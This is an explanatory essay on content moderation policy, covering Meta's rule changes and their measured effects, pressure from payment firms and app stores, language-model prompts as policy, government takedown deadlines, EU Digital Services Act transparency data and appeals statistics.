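The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, did apply one standard to both periods. It used two OpenAI models to classify nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of Congress, from the six months before the change and the six months after. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports large increases in the raw counts. Because the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2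 million to 5.6 million, the last two columns of the table give the rate per 10,000 comments.

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats quadrupled in number but rose by about two-thirds as a share of comments, and harassment did not rise as a share. The growth in comments still matters, partly because Meta may have caused some of it by recommending more political content, which it had begun doing at about the same time. A politician who receives four times as many death threats is also unlikely to be reassured by getting more harmless replies.

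The study cannot isolate the effect of the new rules because the two periods fell on either side of a change of president, which could have made commenters angrier under any policy. The models' labels were also only about 79% accurate, although errors that were equally common in both periods would not create an increase. The best evidence that enforcement played a part comes from Meta's own reports. Automatic removals of the kinds of content concerned fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, which did not make up for the automated searches that Meta had given up. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesman told the news agency AFP that the company could not address the findings because it had not received the report before publication. According to Ynetnews, Wired found that Meta had been sent examples of the comments,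 many of which disappeared shortly before the study came out.

Other studies point the same way but provide weaker evidence. The Anti-Defamation League found a nearly fivefold rise in antisemitic harassment on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress, The Jerusalem Post reported, but its sample began on 1 January 2025, only six days before Meta's announcement. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) describes a survey of 7,000 users, mostly women and LGBTQ people. The campaign groups behind the survey cite it as evidence that vulnerable users were censoring themselves. It doesn't represent users in general, but it suggests that a policy called "more speech" may lead some people to say less. Zuckerberg made the same argument in 2019, when he said that rules against intimidation protected speech because they kept people from being frightened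 into silence, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026).

### A rule change in one sentence

In March 2026 Meta changed how it treats content about QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory, and Antifa, a loose movement of militant anti-fascists. It would now remove such content "when combined with content-level threat signals". Meta announced the change in the last lines of a long report on other subjects, which did not define these signals.

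*Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying “Antifa”* (2026) gives the definition of a threat signal, which The Intercept obtained from internal documents. Saying that you will bring a weapon to an event counts, but so do pictures of weapons, military language, and references to theft, vandalism or past violence, including "historic wars" and "battles". When The Intercept asked about the rule, a spokesperson pointed to the public report.

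Under the internal text, a post that reads "Grandad fought at the Battle of the Bulge. He was antifa before it was cool" is a potential violation because it contains the word "antifa" and mentions a battle. A human moderator would probably recognize a joke about the Second World War and leave the post up. A language model applying the same text might also recognize the joke, or it might remove the post because both elements are present. The post's author could not learn from the public announcement that mentioning a battle from 1944 counts as a sign of a threat.

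It is unclear whether the change made the rules stricter. The Intercept treats it as a new restriction on saying "antifa", and notes that six months earlier Trump had signed an order designating Antifa a domestic terrorist organisation. Meta called it a way to streamline its policies. The new rule may be looser for QAnon, since in 2020 Facebook began removing pages and groups that represented the movement even if they contained nothing violent. Settling the question would require the full internal text from before and after the change.

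### Companies that can cut a platform off

Platforms also answer to other businesses. Advertisers are the most visible, but each one has limited power over the largest platforms. In the summer of 2020, more than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech. Facebook announced a wider ban on hateful advertisements as the boycott grew. But it had millions of other advertisers, and its revenue still rose that quarter.

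App stores have more leverage because only two matter on most phones. Apple requires apps that carry users' posts to filter objectionable material and let people report it. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Apple removed Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, and let it back a few months later with stronger moderation. The Washington Post reported that posts Parler's new AI system labelled as hate would be invisible on iPhones, though people could still click through to them on the web. Parler therefore applied Apple's standard only on Apple's devices and kept its own elsewhere.

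Payment companies can do even more damage. In July 2025, the game shops Steam and itch.io restricted adult games after Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged card companies to stop handling payments for the two sites because they sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for PC games, removed many adult titles and added a rule against content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks and banks. The much smaller itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it checked them, including games unrelated to the campaign's complaints. It began restoring the free ones about a week later.

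Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, the company behind Steam, said that Mastercard had not dealt with it directly. According to Valve, it told its payment processors that it sold only legal games, and they rejected this answer, citing a Mastercard rule against transactions that might damage Mastercard's reputation. Both accounts could be true, because each company only had to worry about what the next one might do, and none had to decide whether a particular game was acceptable.

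Giving in can be rational even if a platform considers the demand unreasonable. Suppose adult games bring in 5% of a shop's revenue, and keeping them carries a 10% chance of losing card payments. Keeping the games then costs 10% of revenue on average, twice as much as removing them, so the shop should remove them even if nearly all its customers would rather it didn't. Steam's new rule also makes its standard impossible to read in full, because it refers to the standards of other companies, which can change them without telling Steam's developers.

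### When the rule becomes a prompt

A platform that gives its policy to a language model can revise a rule without retraining thousands of moderators, which is a major advantage against scams. If a new scam produces 5,000 posts a day and a revised rule takes effect in one day rather than the 30 it would take to reach moderators, 5,000 posts get through instead of 150,000.

A bad revision takes effect as quickly as a good one. Suppose an edit meant to catch the scam also removes 2,000 honest advertisements a day. If the platform learns of the mistake only through appeals that take two weeks, it will have removed 28,000 by then. Writing a rule in an afternoon is therefore most useful to a platform that can also find out by the next morning whether the rule works.

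The people who write the rules may change too. Palla and colleagues observe that machine-learning engineers who refine prompts are now shaping policy, often without any training in it, while policy experts have to learn how models behave. They suggest that companies may come to employ "AI policy translators" to work between the two groups. They also note that recording every small edit would create too much paperwork, but even an altered comma can change decisions, so a company can't safely assume that small edits are unimportant. One solution would be to require a written reason for any edit that changes the verdict on more than a few posts in a fixed test set.

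Secrecy is the greater danger. A prompt is less likely to leak than guidance written for thousands of moderators, because fewer people need to read it. The public learned about Facebook's internal rules in 2017, the examples concerning transgender people in 2025 and the Antifa signals in 2026 because somebody disclosed documents. Platforms have disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them, according to a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, the electoral prosecutor's office complained that Meta had not fully complied with an order to explain how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. Some of Meta's staff have suggested that opaque AI systems can obscure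 contentious decisions, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, although Meta denies political bias.

Platforms have one good reason to keep some prompts private, which is to make evasion harder. A spammer who knows that the system looks for three links in a post will use two. This argument is much weaker for rules about insults or political movements, because someone who reads the rule and avoids breaking it is doing what the platform wants.

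Prompts could make moderation more open than it used to be, because a platform could publish the exact text its model receives, whereas nobody could publish the habits and half-remembered training of 10,000 moderators. If the platform also named the model and the threshold, and anybody could download the model, outsiders could run the same post through the same system and check whether the published rule produces the published decision. In October 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research into how companies should use these models, which gives the Board an opportunity to ask companies to make such checks possible.

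A platform can revise some rules faster than others. It could let staff rewrite the prompt within hours when a new scam appears, but have the change expire after two weeks unless it is approved through the ordinary process. Changes to which insults count as hateful can nearly always wait for that process, since the people they affect have usually been arguing about the subject for years and will still want to comment a month later.

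## What do governments require platforms to remove, keep up or explain?

A platform can rewrite its own rules within hours, but it has to follow the law in every country where it operates. Many countries require platforms to remove certain material, often by a deadline. The European Union also requires them to explain their decisions, and two American states have tried to stop them from removing political opinions.

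### From 48 hours to three

The US Take It Down Act, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. Since May 2026, platforms have had to accept removal requests and act on valid ones within 48 hours. The duty extends to deepfakes and copies of an image, according to official advice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the deadline. Newsroom America reported in May that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, and the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can report a site that misses the deadline.

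India has much shorter deadlines. In February 2026 it cut the time platforms have to obey a court or government order from 36 hours to three, and the time they have to act on a complaint about intimate images from 24 hours to two. A platform that misses a deadline can lose its legal immunity for what users post. Indonesia's communications ministry runs a system called SAMAN, through which it can order platforms to remove content within 4 to 24 hours, according to Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance* (2026).

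| Law or system | What the platform must remove | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation (2021) | Terrorist content named in an official order | 1 hour |
| India's IT Rules, as amended in 2026 | Content named in a court or government order | 3 hours |
| Indonesia's SAMAN | Content named in a government order | 4–24 hours |
| Australia's Online Safety Act (2021) | Content named in a notice from the online safety regulator | Usually 24 hours |
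| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Intimate images published without consent | 48 hours |
| UK Online Safety Act (2023) | Illegal content that the platform knows about | "Swiftly" |

The British law sets no deadline in hours. It requires platforms to treat a post as illegal if they have "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is, which is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

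Some laws regulate accounts or tools instead of individual posts. Since December 2025, Australia has required the largest social networks to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. By January 2026, the government reported that they had restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, and the ban took effect in the first week of December 2026.

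### Why deadlines favour removal

A penalty for leaving illegal content up lowers the probability of illegality at which it makes sense for a platform to remove a post. This threshold is W / (W + M), where W is the weight the platform gives to a wrongful removal and M is the weight it gives to a missed violation. If both are 1, the threshold is 0.5. If the law adds an expected fine worth 8 to each missed violation, M rises to 9 and the threshold falls to 0.1. The platform will then remove a post that it thinks is 85% likely to be lawful.

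The Take It Down Act also lowers W. It protects platforms from lawsuits over images they remove in good faith, even if the images turn out to be lawful. The Act gives the person who posted the image no procedure for objecting and sets no penalty for a false request. A company that cared only about its legal exposure would therefore remove everything anyone asked it to.

A site may also receive more requests than its staff can check before the deadline. For example, staff might be able to check only 6,000 of 10,000 daily requests in time. If the site grants the other 4,000 unread and one in five is unfounded, it takes down 800 lawful images a day. A language model could read all 10,000 requests within minutes, which would help with those that plainly describe something else, such as an unflattering holiday photo. But neither a model nor a human reviewer can tell from a picture whether the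 person in it agreed to its publication.

There is good evidence that companies remove lawful material in response to weak complaints. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted an out-of-copyright nineteenth-century text with ten internet providers and sent each a bogus copyright complaint. Seven of them took the text down. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) found that nearly 30% of the automated copyright requests in a large sample, sent mostly to Google, were of questionable validity. After Britain's child-safety rules took effect in July 2025, BBC Verify found that X and Reddit had put material of public interest behind age checks, including posts about Gaza and a parliamentary debate about grooming gangs.

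The evidence that shorter deadlines make this worse is weaker. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave platforms 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts, with fines of up to €50 million, and critics expected them to delete whatever users reported. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed only 27% of the items reported under the law, and Twitter 11%. Those figures don't show whether the removals were right, or whether the companies had begun to remove more before anyone complained. A 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech, an advocacy group and research centre, found that at least 87.5% of the deleted comments it examined in Germany, France and Sweden were legal. But some of those comments may have broken a platform's own rules, and page owners or the commenters themselves may have deleted others. India's cut in its deadline from 36 hours to three would be a much better test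 if platforms published what they removed before and after the change, and how often they later restored it.

### What Europe wants explained

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, sets no general deadline for removal, but a platform that learns of illegal content must act promptly or risk liability for it. Platforms must clearly describe how they moderate content, including any use of algorithms and human review, and apply their rules with regard for users' rights. When a platform restricts a post, it must give the user a statement of reasons that covers what it restricted, under which rule or law, and whether it used automation.

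The DSA places extra duties on the biggest platforms and search engines, those that about 10% of the EU's population visit each month, and the European Commission enforces these duties (Peers, 2026). These services must assess and reduce the risks they create for society. They must also publish measures of how accurate their automated systems are for each official EU language.

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a statement of reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the law gives no benchmark for this, so each platform decides how much detail is reasonable. For the woman who quoted a slur to complain about it, a good statement would explain why the platform thought the exception for condemning a slur did not apply, rather than just say "hateful conduct". A language model can write such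 an explanation for every post it removes at little cost, which no team of reviewers could do, but the explanation may not give the model's real reason for removing the post.

Platforms send a copy of each statement to a public database that the Commission runs. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this revolutionary, because earlier reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more. A serious limitation is that the database leaves out the post itself to protect privacy, so researchers can see that a platform removed something for "violence" but cannot check whether it was violent. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that every published statement records whether the decision was automated and has a required field for the facts the platform relied on.

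### What 630 million statements show

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected all 630 million statements that eight social networks submitted for the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day. TikTok classed most of its decisions as fully automated, while X classed nearly all of its decisions as not automated.

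X's answer is hard to believe, because the same data show that X often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram classed no decisions in the database as fully automated, although Meta's transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described this contradiction, so Meta had time to fix it. The database shows that automation is widespread in Europe, but nobody can use it to calculate what share of decisions were fully automated.

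The counts are unreliable too. They should match the totals that platforms publish in separate reports, since platforms have had to use a common format since July 2025. The table compares the counts with those totals for decisions that platforms made on their own initiative under their own rules, excluding YouTube's advertisements.

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the company's report |
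|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None in this category | 20.9 million |

For decisions that began with a report of illegal content, Snapchat has the opposite mismatch, with nearly 1.8 million in the database and 2,961 in its own report. Some of these gaps probably exist because companies file the same decision differently. Others exist because companies didn't file statements. TikTok submitted none on 36 days, and X submitted almost none for the first eight weeks. Half of X's statements arrived more than a month after the decision, though the law requires companies to submit them "without undue delay".

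The published accuracy figures are no easier to interpret. These are some of the ones that companies reported for their automated systems:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 |

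Facebook's perfect accuracy means little because violations are rare. If 50 posts in a million break a rule, a system that catches 26 of them and wrongly flags one other post has the same precision and recall as Facebook's, and its accuracy is 99.9975%, which rounds to 1.0000.

YouTube's recall of 0.0015 would mean that its systems catch 15 violations in every 10,000, which is so low that YouTube has probably defined the measure differently from the other companies. Meta reports a precision of 96% for Facebook here, but in the same half-year it estimated that about one in ten of its removals worldwide was a mistake. Both figures could be correct, since they cover different regions and perhaps different systems, but readers have no way to reconcile them. Each company also supplies the reference labels for its own test. Only Facebook and Instagram gave results for all 24 official languages.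 X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, which makes it hard to judge how well their systems work in Hungarian or Maltese.

Over 99.8% of statements in the database give a breach of the platform's own terms as the reason, rather than a breach of law, according to an earlier estimate that Ranucci and colleagues cite. Some of the content removed for this reason may also be illegal. Snapchat marked 28.9% of its decisions under its own terms as also involving illegal content, and LinkedIn and Pinterest say that when content breaks both the law and their terms, they report it as a breach of their terms. A company has good reason to do this, because it knows its own rules, while a claim of illegality requires it to interpret the criminal law of up to 27 countries. In practice, then, European law requires platforms to explain how they apply their own rules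 far more often than it provides the rules they apply.

### European enforcement by December 2026

As of 6 November 2026, the European Commission had not fined a social network under the DSA for its decisions about which posts to remove or leave up. It had listed three DSA fines. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and its treatment of researchers (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In 2026 it fined two online marketplaces, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million).

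On 30 November, the European Commission bound Meta to its promises to simplify the reporting of illegal content on Facebook and Instagram and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), and they will be able to choose a category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation. Meta also agreed to improve its complaints system. Easier reporting should bring in more reports, which will give Meta another reason to let models sort them.

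Three days later the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes millions of these advertisements, seen billions of times in the EU. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's suggested remedies include better detection and "adequate training and resources to human reviewers", when Meta is replacing human reviewers with AI. The case shows that the DSA's duty to reduce risks can pressure a company to remove more, although the law sets no quota.

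The most closely watched case concerns Grok, the chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask it to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse and argues that if regulators cannot enforce the law here, there is little hope of enforcing it against more contested kinds of harm. The Commission opened its investigation in January 2026. It has also begun to bring chatbots under the DSA directly. In August it designated ChatGPT, which has 159 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large online search engine.

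### Can a government order posts to stay up?

In 2021 Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida barred them from banning political candidates. Both states also required platforms to explain their removals. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction.

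The Supreme Court decided the cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and sent both back to the lower courts because they had not properly considered everything the laws might cover. Writing for the majority, Justice Elena Kagan advised those courts that a platform choosing which posts to show, remove or label is engaged in expression, much like a newspaper editor, and that a state may not interfere just because it wants a different balance of views. The Court did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own.

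Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but wrote separately about automation. She reasoned that the First Amendment protects people's decision to remove posts that support a certain candidate, even when an algorithm deletes them. She was less sure about platform owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it simply to remove "hateful" content. She questioned whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a large language model determines what is hateful.

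Legal scholars had already disagreed about whether an algorithm's output is protected speech, mostly when writing about search results and chatbots. Stuart Benjamin, in *Algorithms and Speech* (2013), argued that an algorithm's output is still its makers' speech when they built it to apply their judgments about what matters. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), would protect what language models write, partly because companies shape it through training and partly because readers have a right to receive it. Peter Salib disagreed in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that developers do not choose or foresee what a model will write, so its output does not express their views.

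These arguments suggest that, in moderation, the answer depends on how detailed the platform's instructions to the model are. A platform that writes a 10,000-word policy, tests it on hundreds of posts and corrects the model's mistakes is close to Barrett's first example. If it types only "remove hateful content", it has left its supplier to decide what counts as hateful. Fasching and Lelkes found that suppliers' systems classify hate speech differently, and it would be odd to call that difference the platform's opinion if nobody there knew about it.

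Still, the platform chose the tool and can see its results. In *Hurley* (1995) the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade even though they had let in nearly every group that applied, and held that a speaker does not need a single clear message. A company that reads a sample of its model's removals and keeps the model could argue that it has adopted the model's standard. This argument seems good only if the platform actually checks the removals.

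No court has settled the question, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida cited Barrett's doubts in an early ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The judge declined at that stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. If courts took the same view of automated moderation, a state could more easily require it to be politically neutral. Platforms would then have a legal reason, as well as practical ones, to write detailed policies and keep a record of how people applied them.

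### The US campaign against "censorship"

Since 2025 the US government has treated much content moderation as censorship, especially when a foreign law requires it. The FTC opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" in February 2025. That August its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy European or British rules might break US consumer law. In December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, who oversaw the DSA as a European commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The government has also said it will join X's attempt to overturn its €120 million fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

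The DSA fines so far on two Chinese companies, AliExpress and Temu, total more than six times the fine on X. That fits poorly with American officials, who often describe the law as an attack on American companies. The objection about jurisdiction is more serious, because a platform that applies one policy worldwide, as Meta largely does, can end up removing posts by people in the United States under a rule it adopted to satisfy EU or British regulators.

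The same government has also pressed companies to take things down. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, and Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded it. During his current term, Trump has also collected settlements from Meta ($25 million), YouTube ($24.5 million) and X (about $10 million) over the suspension of his accounts in 2021. These settlements may make the companies more cautious in later moderation decisions.

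The Constitution limits this kind of pressure, but the limit is hard to enforce. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it dismissed a lawsuit over the Biden administration's contacts with platforms about Covid-19 and elections, because the plaintiffs had not shown that those contacts caused the removal of their posts. Language models could make that link even harder to prove. If a platform reworded a model's prompt after an official complained, the model could remove 50,000 posts that the official never mentioned.

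### Blocking on a state's orders

Some governments tell platforms directly what to block. When a post breaks a country's law but not Meta's own rules, Meta may hide it only in that country, which is called geoblocking. Meta restricted over 27 million items on Facebook and Instagram this way in the second half of 2025, down from over 35 million in the first half.

Indonesia accounts for nearly all of these restricted items. Meta's *Indonesia* reports over 27 million there, the vast majority restricted for allegedly breaking gambling laws. Indonesian law obliges Meta to find and block such material itself. Meta restricted only about 24,000 items, fewer than one in 1,000, after a report from the communications ministry. The state therefore set the standard, and Meta used software to apply it. Meta does not disclose how many of the 27 million items promoted gambling, so nobody outside the company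 can tell how many card games, jokes or news reports it blocked by mistake.

The Indonesian government still thinks Meta does too little. In March 2026 the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, led an unannounced visit to the company's Jakarta office, as The Jakarta Post's *Govt confronts Meta over compliance* (2026) reported. The ministry said Meta had complied with just 28.47% of its notices about illegal or harmful content, including disinformation, slander and gambling. A platform that ignores an order under SAMAN can be fined up to 500 million rupiah (about $29,000) per item or have its whole service blocked. Officials can also get platforms to act without an order. TikTok suspended its live video feature during national protests in 2025 after the ministry summoned it. TikTok called the decision voluntary, and the government denied ordering it, Global Voices reported.

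A platform can sometimes refuse part of a government's demand. Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies* describes a demand from Vietnam concerning 100 pages and profiles linked to activists and political organisations abroad that criticise the government. Refusing could have led to penalties and to limits on Meta's services there. Meta found that the content broke none of its own rules, but it temporarily restricted 23 of the pages and profiles in Vietnam and left the other 77 unrestricted.

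China goes further and regulates the models as well as the posts. Its 2020 rules on online content ban material that threatens national security or the state's honour, and direct platforms to resist merely "undesirable" material, such as sensational headlines and celebrity gossip. Since 2023, providers of public AI services have had to uphold "core socialist values" and retrain any model that produces forbidden content. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so companies cannot make a model safe by having it refuse every political question.

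These rules could matter outside China because platforms elsewhere use Chinese models. Meta's researchers trained Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to moderate content. That does not show that Qwen applies Chinese standards to Facebook posts, and Meta's further training may well have overridden any tendency to do so. To find out, a platform would have to test the model, for example by comparing how it treats insults aimed at different governments.

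### Public law or private rules

People who want governments to set the limits of speech argue that nobody elected Meta. A parliament debates its laws in public, voters can replace it, and courts can strike down what it passes. By contrast, a small group at Meta rewrote the company's hate speech rules in about six weeks. The public process can also protect speech. In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a law that would have given platforms 24 hours to remove hateful posts, partly because the law would have encouraged them to delete lawful ones.

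Opponents reply that a private rule leaves people free to speak somewhere else, while a state's rule applies everywhere in the country. They also doubt that platforms under threat of large fines make independent decisions. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin calls it "collateral censorship" when a government makes one company liable for another person's speech, because the company has little reason to defend that speech. Daphne Keller, another American legal scholar, warned in *Who Do You Sue?* (2019) that officials could combine the two powers by persuading platforms to remove lawful posts under their own terms. The speaker then cannot sue the state, which issued no order, or the platform, which only enforced its contract.

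The case for government rules is strongest for a narrow ban on intimate images shared without consent. The public has a clear interest in such a ban, and a private company has no better claim to decide the matter. Vietnam also cited published laws in its demand, including its penal code, but those laws let a government silence its critics, so a legal basis is not enough. Informal pressure is the hardest to defend in any country, because the public can't vote on the rule and has no judge to review it.

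Users can contest a government's demand only if they know about it. Meta says it tells people in most cases which state authority asked for a restriction. It does not do this everywhere, primarily because of legal obligations and regulatory considerations. The exceptions include India, Brazil, Mexico and Hong Kong.

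## How can a decision or a rule be challenged?

Suppose a woman in Lyon writes an Instagram post quoting a slur that a man used on the bus, and Instagram removes it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, she can complain to Instagram and take the dispute to an independent body. She can also go to court. A user in the United States can also complain to Instagram, but mainly because Meta chooses to allow it.

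### From the notice to the courtroom

A notice that says only "hateful conduct" gives a user little to argue against. The user has at least six months to complain to Instagram, free of charge, and EU law requires a "timely" answer but sets no deadline. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could neither explain an appeal nor send evidence. Meta has promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). For example, a parent accused over a medical photograph could then attach the clinic's request for it.

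It is unclear who or what will read these files. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain this and say how much of the work it will automate. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of its case did not mean it had found Meta compliant. The Commission has no other case open on Meta's complaint routes.

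If Instagram rejects the woman's complaint, she can go to an out-of-court dispute body, an organisation that a national regulator has certified as independent. The platform pays most of the cost, and users pay little or nothing. The body's decision does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the process "in good faith".

Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up what the largest platforms, including marketplaces, reported for the second half of 2025:

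| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Cases decided | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform | The platform | "Timely" | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Dispute body | Outside reviewers | 90 days, or 180 for complex cases | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Court | A judge | No fixed limit | No central count | Unknown |

The first row leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which did not disclose their outcomes. Very few people go beyond the first stage. Users submitted about one dispute to an outside body for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided.

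Only a court can force a platform to act. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook must tell users when it removes a post, and must normally warn them before suspending an account and let them respond. In the Netherlands, the legal researcher Danny Mekić sued X after it restricted his account in October 2023, and an Amsterdam court ruled in July 2024 that X had not explained the restriction properly. The ruling came about nine months after the restriction, which is quick for a lawsuit but too slow to be of much use to someone posting about current news. In 2021 Eric Goldman and Jess Miers reviewed dozens of US lawsuits over removed content and closed accounts, and found that platforms had won nearly all of them.

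### What a reversal rate measures

A reversal rate of 39.1% can come from a much lower error rate, because people who think they have been wronged are more likely to complain. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. Half of the 100 wronged users appeal, and so do 5% of the other 900. That makes 50 appeals against mistaken removals and 45 against correct ones. If the platform judges every appeal correctly, it reverses 53% of the removals appealed, although only 10% of all its removals were mistakes.

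In general, if e is the share of decisions that are wrong, and a and b are the shares of wronged and other users who appeal, then:

reversal rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

The share of complaints that lead to a reversal equals the share of removals that are mistakes only if wronged users and other users are equally likely to appeal. In Maynard's tally, Facebook and Instagram reversed between 30% and 40% of complaints, while Meta has estimated that about one in ten of its removals is a mistake. Both figures could be right if wronged users were four to six times as likely to appeal as the rest. The comparison is rough because Meta's estimate is worldwide, while the tally covers the EU, where users can also complain about posts that a platform left up.

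The formula also assumes that the platform judges appeals correctly. YouTube reversed its decision in only 9.6% of complaints, compared with 46.2% at TikTok. YouTube may make fewer mistakes or be worse at admitting them. It may also receive more unfounded complaints, since it suspended about 1.5 million users' right to complain for filing "manifestly unfounded" ones. But those suspensions could also be a way of punishing people for objecting.

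A reversal rate makes a poor target because a platform could lower it by rejecting more good appeals. Multiplying the rate by the number of appeals does, however, give a rough minimum for the number of mistakes. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports 165 million appeals since the law took effect, 30% of them successful. Unless many of those reversals were wrong, platforms made tens of millions of mistakes, plus any that nobody appealed.

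### Winning without a hearing

The 85.5% at the second stage calls for even more caution. The most detailed source is Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in those 12 months and could accept about half of them. It made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 72% of the decisions, it never saw the disputed content because the platform did not send it. If the platform has not sent the content after 30 days, the Centre can rule for the user by default.

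The Centre decided against platforms in 88% of cases if default rulings are included, and in 59% of cases where it could see the content. Maynard's tally does not separate default rulings, so they probably account for much of its 85.5% figure too.

| Subject of the dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Content left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
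| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 35% in the last row is weak evidence in platforms' favour because it comes from a small, selective group of the more than 5,000 disputes about suspensions that the Centre had accepted. The figure is too low if companies send the evidence mainly when it supports them, and we can't tell from this group whether they do.

One reason for the missing evidence is a disagreement over what counts as "behaviour". Users can take a dispute to these bodies when a platform acts because of information they shared, but some platforms reply that they closed the account because of how the user behaved. ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a joint paper by ten dispute bodies, accepts this reply in cases such as spreading malware or logging in from blocked devices. The bodies object when platforms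 give it for users suspended over a series of posts or accused of impersonation, which usually consists of a name, a picture and some posts. They say such replies have shut out thousands of cases. One sample refusal cited "account integrity and authenticity policies", and the bodies point out that Meta has no single policy by that name.

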